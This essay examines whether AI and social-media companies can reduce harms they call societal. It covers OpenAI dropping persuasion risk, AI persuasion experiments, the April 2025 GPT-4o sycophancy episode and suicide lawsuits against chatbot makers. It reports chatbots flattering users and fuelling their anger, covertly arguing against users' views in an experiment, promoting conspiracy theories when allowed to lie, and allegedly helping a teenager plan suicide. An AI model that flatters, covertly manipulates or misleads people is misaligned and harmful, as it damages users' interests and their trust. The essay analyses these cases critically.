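Political polarization in the United States fits DeepMind's definition well. It has many causes, and no single change by Facebook, a broadcaster or a voter would have prevented it. Yet Facebook was able to stop rewarding angry reactions, limit long chains of reshares and stop recommending political groups, and it did each at some point.

A harm can be structural even when a single company could reduce it. Between 1978 and 2016, the average gap between Americans' feelings towards their own party and the other party grew by about 18 degrees. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Facebook's ranking caused one of those degrees. With a different ranking, the gap would still have grown by 17 degrees, so the harm would still count as structural. But Facebook could have made the gap one degree smaller across the whole country.

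Nobody knows the real figure. Experiments that changed individual users' feeds found effects on this kind of measure ranging from nothing to about two degrees, and they could not detect indirect effects. The definition does not help narrow this down, because it depends on whether one change would have prevented the harm, whereas a design lever only has to reduce it. A harm can be structural whether a given developer's contribution is large, small or zero.

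One diagram in the plan describes structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault", which does not follow from the definition. Facebook kept rewarding angry reactions until September 2020, although its own data scientists had linked them to misinformation the year before. Americans would have been polarized anyway, but Facebook was still responsible for the delay. The episode also shows that a company with plenty of time to counteract a slow harm may not use it.

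DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks out of this plan is still defensible. A research team has to limit its scope, and Dragan and colleagues mention separate work at the company on harmful content, bias and transparency.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). The framework initially tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One concern was that strong persuasion, which is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, could become almost effortless with a model.

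The framework rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model posed a low persuasion risk if it was about as convincing as a poor article, and a medium risk if it matched typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It posed a high risk if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and a critical risk if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated high after the company had added safeguards, and from further developing one that still rated critical.

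OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced this version in April of that year, dropped persuasion. It tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, but not persuasion, to a second list of dangers that needed more study before it could track them fully.

To stay on the main list, a danger now had to meet five criteria:

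- OpenAI can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not already do the same thing with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". This is a claim about whose job it is to solve them, and because it covers only "many" of the challenges, some of the work is still OpenAI's.

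OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three ways the company would continue to handle persuasion. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. As its contribution to a societal solution, it cited its work with an industry group on standards for recording where pictures and videos come from, and its support for state bills on the subject.

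The Model Spec can influence a model before release, but restrictions and investigations mostly catch people who break the rules once the model is out. OpenAI also no longer named a level of persuasiveness at which it would withhold a model.

### Was OpenAI right to drop it?

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the decision for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their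 systems began to pose them.

An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical or biological attack. Persuasion can indeed do good, for example when a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory.

His point about testing is only partly right. That same spring, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute were measuring how far OpenAI's own models could shift political opinions. Deciding what result should stop a release is much harder. Nobody knows how many percentage points of opinion change would make a model equivalent to a country-wide change agent, so OpenAI's old thresholds had little practical use. OpenAI could have replaced them with better ones, or at least put persuasion on its list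 for further study.

OpenAI's argument is stronger on the last criterion, because some effects of persuasion can be undone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots increased participants' belief in the theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. But the effects of a much more persuasive model could be harder to reverse, because the people it convinced might see no need for a correction.

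Google went in the other direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of OpenAI's document. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google therefore thought manipulation could meet a standard of severe harm, though its threshold is also hard to quantify. Because the threshold concerns misuse, it would not cover a change in public opinion that nobody intended.

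European rules have since reduced the difference between the two companies. Both signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, which commits them to assessing harmful manipulation. OpenAI agreed to assess this very similar risk for European regulators within about four months of dropping persuasion from its own framework.

### What developers can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested how much a model's persuasiveness depends on its developers' choices. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model that researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants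 with others who had no persuasive conversation.

Some of the differences came from post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Others came from the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation.

| What changed | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |
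| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Post-training two open models to choose the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.5 |

The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the larger effects in the table are substantial. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed mainly in OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the newer version more persuasive, but its choices had that result.

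The method that Hackenburg and colleagues used on the open models (which anyone can download and modify) closely resembles feed ranking. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's mind the most, and the chatbot sent that one. The main difference is that a feed usually predicts clicks and comments.

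The more persuasive models and prompts worked mainly by making more factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. But false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but no measurable gain in persuasion. A different kind of post-training, in which models imitated successful conversations, raised accuracy by about 5 points with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. Developers may therefore be able to make a persuasive chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

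Costello and colleagues found that developers can also make it harder for others to use a model to mislead people. Several leading models promoted conspiracy theories effectively when the researchers asked them to and allowed them to lie. A simple instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced the effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. OpenAI released it after removing persuasion from its framework, so the company had evidently not stopped training its models to resist this kind of misuse.

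Persuasiveness also varies between companies' models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. This is weaker evidence of deliberate choice, since a model may be more persuasive simply because it is more capable. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models told to argue for one side changed people's positions, while models that only gave information had no detectable effect. Developers decide whether a model will follow an instruction to take sides, and they write some of those instructions themselves.

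### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

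The researchers then invited the debaters back and coached them with a tool that showed how the AI would have replied in their place. The AI still beat them by about 4 points. It normally answered almost instantly, in about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when it had to write at roughly their length and speed.

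Developers could therefore adjust reply length and speed to limit persuasion, at least in principle. Most users would dislike a chatbot that took 90 seconds to answer a recipe question, and its developer would lose customers. But a developer could limit reply length only when the conversation turns to politics. Nobody has yet shown that users would tolerate this or that it would reduce persuasion in everyday use.

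Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI model or a professional from a fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the professionals raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Individuals do choose what to believe, as Andrew Bosworth of Facebook had argued, but these participants could not tell which claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

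OpenAI's preferred societal remedy, keeping records of where content came from, would not help much here because such records can expose a fake photograph but cannot show whether a chatbot's argument is sound. Labeling text as AI-written would not be enough either, since earlier research cited in the same study found that such labels do not make messages less persuasive.

### Persuasion outside experiments

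People in these studies had agreed to a conversation about politics, and most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

The best test of everyday use is an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

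Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through a political argument.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of OpenAI's decision. If the effect in ordinary use is this small, persuasion is far from a harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a chatbot might have more opportunities to persuade people on a subject that comes up more often. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. Like the other persuasion experiments, this one measured opinions on issues, so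 it does not show whether chatbots make people dislike the other party.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a reasonable argument against the more alarming predictions, but it is weaker against small or hidden effects, which would be hard to see in an election result.

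The experiments on open models also lend some support to OpenAI's remark about societal solutions. The post-training method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A propagandist whom OpenAI turns away can therefore use a model that OpenAI does not control, so, as with Facebook and polarization, one company cannot solve the whole problem.

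OpenAI controls what its own chatbot tells users, and the covert experiment shows why testing that matters. Someone who talks to a chatbot about many subjects cannot easily tell whether it consistently argues against their views on one of them, but the developer can read the chatbot's instructions and test its answers before release.

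## Chatbots, flattery and emotional reliance

For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT flattered and agreed with its users far more than OpenAI had intended, a serious fault that the company's pre-release tests had missed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Disputes over sycophancy and emotional reliance are the closest AI equivalent to the disputes over Instagram, because one company designs the product, can change how it behaves and holds the records of what users write to it.

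### How user ratings made GPT-4o more flattering

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update, explains how the company revises such a model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

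The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

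OpenAI has not published its weights, but a simplified formula with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

reward = quality + w × user approval

Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer might score 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If the total score is quality plus w times approval, the frank answer scores higher when w is 0.2 (0.88 to 0.68), but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 1 (1.4 to 1.2).

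Facebook's extra points for angry reactions worked similarly. But a feed formula only reorders posts other people have written, whereas training changes the model itself, so its effects can appear in conversations that nobody has rated. OpenAI found that the updated GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval. No test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

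The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI responded much faster than Facebook did to the problem with angry reactions, partly because the flattery was so blatant. A smaller increase in flattery might have passed unnoticed, or looked like an improvement in the ratings.

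OpenAI also accepted responsibility for fixing the problem. Users had supplied the ratings, but OpenAI wrote, "It's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target, but someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

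### The study with MIT

OpenAI had already been studying emotional reliance with researchers at the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports two studies. In one, software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, and the team surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average could hide the people most at risk, as it could for Instagram.

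The other study was a randomized trial, described more fully in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice, some for personal conversations and others to discuss different subjects. They sent more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

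The effects of voice depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used it. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more, the same difficulty Candice Odgers raised about teenagers and social media. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare versions of ChatGPT but not show whether using it at all makes people lonelier.

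OpenAI published these results about a month before the sycophantic update. In its account of that failure, the company acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its process for deciding whether to release a model.

### Counting users in distress

The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis and reported how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved the chatbot's answers.

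| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory answers, real conversations | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Satisfactory answers on hard test cases, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

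The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together.

OpenAI's estimates are also less certain than they look, because detecting rare events produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The company would then estimate that 0.19 percent of users are in crisis, when the true share is 0.1 percent. OpenAI warned of this problem and said its estimates might change materially.

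The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse. OpenAI pointed out that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies", so some of ChatGPT's many users will inevitably be distressed. This is a fair point about suicidal thoughts, which people had long before chatbots, but it does not explain emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which can only develop through using it.

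The improvements are good evidence that OpenAI's design choices can change how the chatbot answers. On hard cases involving psychosis or mania, the previous version of GPT-5 had responded acceptably 27 percent of the time, and retraining raised this to 92 percent within months. OpenAI had chosen those cases because models were likely to fail them, so 27 percent was not the success rate in ordinary use.

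It is harder to say how large the improvement was. OpenAI defined what counted as a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and then measured how often it did. heise online's *ChatGPT* questioned why the comparison switched between GPT-4o and the earlier GPT-5. The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did, and they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of ratings. Above all, none of the figures measures what happened to the people who read the answers. OpenAI could learn more by introducing such an update in stages and comparing how users of the old and new versions fare, though it would have to justify leaving some users with the worse version for longer.

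Even so, OpenAI volunteered figures that were bound to produce bad headlines, whereas Meta ended Project Mercury after an unfavourable pilot and did not publish the result. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because outsiders saw Facebook's less flattering research only after a leak. Nobody has leaked a comparable collection from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot know what it measured and did not publish. The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually bring such documents into court, as lawsuits did for Meta.

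The estimates also support part of the developers' case. Even if the three groups did not overlap, more than 99 percent of users would show none of these signs in a given week. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Benefits can also be harder to see than harms, because nobody files a lawsuit if a conversation with ChatGPT persuades them to call a friend instead of harming themselves. Still, a product that helps most of its users can be unnecessarily dangerous for a few.

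### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for help with homework in September 2024 and later confided in it about his mental health. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed. His parents blame GPT-4o's existing design, including its humanlike manner and tendency to agree.

Adam's parents allege that over several months the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their complaint, quoted in Arshad (2025), *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". According to the family, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family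 of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also say OpenAI had the technology to end it, because it was already blocking requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use the same method for self-harm.

That last allegation concerns a way of intervening that OpenAI had but did not use. Ending the conversation may not have been the right intervention, because it might have left a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. Alerting his parents was another option, and OpenAI introduced such alerts about a month after the family sued.

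In a November 2025 filing reported by Carrier Management, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that people in his life had ignored him when he reached out. The company added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

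This is a claim about causation, and only the full record can settle it. His earlier suicidal thoughts show that his distress did not begin with ChatGPT, but they do not rule out that ChatGPT contributed, just as abuse at home did not rule out a contribution from the platforms in Kaley's case against Meta and Google. The 100 referrals are evidence in OpenAI's favour, but a referral may do little good if other answers in the same conversation undermine it.

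OpenAI also denied responsibility for how Adam used ChatGPT. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, the company said that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", the harm resulted from Adam's own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things. It also pointed out that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

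The claim that this use was unforeseeable is weak. In its account of the sycophancy episode, written within a month of Adam's death, OpenAI mentioned that it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. By the time it filed its answer, it had estimated that more than a million people a week were raising the subject in ways that suggested planning or intent. OpenAI can prohibit a use in its terms, but a teenager in crisis is unlikely to check them.

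OpenAI has not argued that it was unable to make ChatGPT safer, and it could hardly do so after advertising a 65 percent improvement. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to make its case in a way that respects the complexity of real people's lives. It later asked the public to "reserve judgment", because initial complaints often leave out important circumstances. This request is reasonable, since the published excerpts come mostly from the two sides' lawyers, who have no interest in quoting passages that hurt their own case.

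No jury has heard the case. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court, in *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), combined it with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the move, and the Raines had opposed it. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by December 1, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Microsoft is also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

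Several of the lawyers come from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was founded to sue platforms, and they use a similar theory of defective design. Besides sycophancy, they object to ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its display of humanlike empathy and its tendency to prolong conversations. Defects may be hard to separate from useful features. For example, a chatbot that doesn't retain a user's earlier mention of suicide is less able to recognise a crisis.

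One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His father alleges that ChatGPT continued a conversation about suicide and alerted nobody. If he is right, the new safeguards failed at least once in the kind of conversation they were meant for. They could still have greatly reduced the number of bad answers without eliminating them.

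Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. Their main accusation, explained in Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company described its products as safe when they were not. They also present sycophancy as a way to increase engagement and build dependence. OpenAI's public account of the April update does little to support the second accusation, because it describes a mistake in training and not a plan to keep people talking. Their deception claim resembles the one New Mexico won against Meta.

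### Product, service or speech

The first American ruling on these questions came in a case against Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using the app intensively. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that the characters' words were protected speech. If a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff can sue under strict liability, which may require the maker to pay for harm caused by a defective design even if it took reasonable care. Both arguments are legal forms of the remit claim, because they would limit what the company owes its users whether or not the app had harmed them.

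In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Lawyers disagree about how much this decided. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the product question remained open. On speech, the judge wrote only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, goes too far in concluding that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's output. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court will test the ruling in her case.

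OpenAI now makes the same argument in San Francisco, where it says ChatGPT is a service. Whether this argument succeeds may depend on which feature a family blames. Training on user approval looks like a design choice, while a single harmful sentence looks more like speech or bad advice.

Section 230 probably gives chatbot developers much less protection than it gives platforms, because a chatbot composes its own answers. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought the law's protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", and the Daily Journal noted that no court had explicitly extended them that far. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out that the Florida ruling did not address Section 230. The question is unsettled, but an AI developer would have difficulty claiming that it merely hosts other people's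 words.

Developers can still deny that they had a duty to act. A woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is about control, since a company cannot prevent a crime it cannot foresee. The second is about remit, or whether warning people was OpenAI's job, and it would apply even if the company had noticed something suspicious.

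What a developer knew also matters in cases about failure to warn. When a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, he said the company might have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk to other people, according to the Daily Journal. Each estimate OpenAI publishes can help a future plaintiff show that it knew of a danger, so a company might conclude that it is safer not to measure these risks.

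### Changes made under pressure

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. That month it also announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which OpenAI says follow safety rules more consistently. In January 2026, it began using activity patterns to predict which users are under 18 and giving those users a more restricted version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised adults the option of naming a trusted contact for the company to notify.

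Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up, and the record of Instagram's optional tools gives little reason to expect that most will. Age prediction does not depend on parents, but it will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults. A further update in May 2026 addressed warning signs scattered across a long conversation. OpenAI described this as a difficult, long-term challenge.

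Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect in late November. The company gave up part of its core business to do this, which is good evidence that it could restrict access. The ban itself doesn't show how many teenagers it helped, and some of them presumably moved to other chatbots.

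OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show that removing a harmful feature can hurt people too. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* and concluded that responsibility "runs inversely to control", because companies can change a companion whenever they like, while users have to cope with the consequences. Some users also felt stigmatised by safety features meant to protect them.

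Those 20 people came from online communities devoted to AI companions, so they are not representative of ordinary users, but a change of model affects this group most. They wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market. Their attachment gives a developer a commercial reason to keep a model that its safety staff might prefer to withdraw.

State laws now require some of these protections. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours by default. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

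Eom and colleagues doubt that warnings do much, because warnings rely on users stopping once informed. A reminder every three hours is also a very light restriction, since a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would never see it. Neither law limits sycophancy or regulates what a developer rewards in training. But from July 2027 operators in California must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures.

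## How far the platform record is a precedent for AI

Many writers on technology policy think the history of social media should make people wary when an AI developer calls a harm societal. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. Platforms contributed to harms that they described as societal.
2. They had design levers that would have reduced those harms.
3. They left some levers unused because using them would have cost engagement or money, and nobody made them act.
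4. AI developers have similar levers and incentives, and make similar disclaimers.

If all four are true, an AI developer's statement that a harm is societal is poor evidence that the developer cannot reduce it. Some writers go further and argue that governments should regulate AI now, without waiting for proof of harm. An objection to early regulation can be right without refuting the first conclusion.

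### Who makes the argument

The security expert Bruce Schneier has made versions of this argument with two co-authors. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2024) lists five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service) and monopoly. It predicted pressure to put advertisements into chatbot conversations, where users would struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. The sequel, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025), names four choices that they think Americans got wrong with social media and now face again: who is liable for what the technology does, how to protect personal data, whether to tax the companies for the costs they impose on the public, and which products to use.

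*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, by the political scientist Allison Stanger and Schneier (2026), is more directly about disclaimers and collects defences that companies have offered in court. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was legally separate from the airline and responsible for its own conduct. Google told a court in Munich that nobody should trust an AI-written search summary without checking it. xAI argued in Colorado that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's output is protected speech.

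Stanger and Schneier conclude that companies treat a chatbot's output as human speech when they claim rights and as the machine's own doing when they face blame. The pattern is looser than they suggest, since most of the examples come from different companies and defendants often offer a court inconsistent defences. But if courts accepted both positions, nobody would be held responsible for what a chatbot says. These defences have not always worked. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said, and a Munich court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing a summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams.

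Companies also shift responsibility to users in less formal ways, as Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. ChatGPT displays a reminder to check important information, and the companion app Replika warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases a chatbot had invented. They object to warnings that take the place of better design. Their objection seems fair, because a reminder to check facts does little good if the chatbot states its errors as confidently as everything else.

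### What the platform cases support

The claim that platforms could act to reduce harm has the most evidence. Facebook stopped promoting posts for drawing angry reactions, YouTube recommended fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, and Meta agreed in a settlement to silence teenagers' notifications.

The platforms contributed more to some harms than to others. The psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel treat polarization as the main lesson, writing in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026) that platforms set out to maximize engagement and that "polarization was the byproduct". The feed experiments, which found small or no effects on hostility, do not justify that much confidence. The philosopher Dan Williams argues instead, in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), that social media removed the gatekeepers who had kept many popular opinions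 out of public view, so it revealed and normalized those opinions more than it created them.

Among the harms attributed to social media, the evidence is weakest for polarization, so it is a weaker precedent for AI than misinformation or child safety. Facebook's data scientists linked misinformation to particular parts of the ranking formula, and Instagram found in its own test that it was recommending teenagers to likely predators.

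The platforms also had reasons other than profit for not making changes that could have reduced harm. Facebook reportedly decided against extending one successful change because of its effect on engagement, and lost revenue was a reason not to hide like counts. But executives also worried about political fairness and paternalism, and several experiments found that making a feed less hostile reduced engagement only slightly or not at all. If some of the rejected changes would have had little effect on revenue, profit cannot be the whole explanation. An AI developer that sells no advertising could still neglect a problem because fixing it would be controversial, or because no team had the authority to insist on a fix.

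### The tobacco comparison

Critics of technology companies often cite the tobacco industry as a precedent. The blog post *Regulation Works* (2026) says that companies claiming to be "just a platform" are doing exactly what tobacco companies did. The British researchers Doll and Hill published their study of smoking and lung cancer in 1950. In 1964 the US Surgeon General declared that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry kept resisting until 1998.

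In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla make a narrower comparison, between large technology companies' funding of university research and the tobacco industry's. They warn that this funding gives companies influence over the academics who ought to scrutinise them. This comparison holds up better. The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 needed Meta's cooperation, and OpenAI helped to carry out the main research on ChatGPT and emotional reliance. In both cases outsiders depended on the company for the data, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

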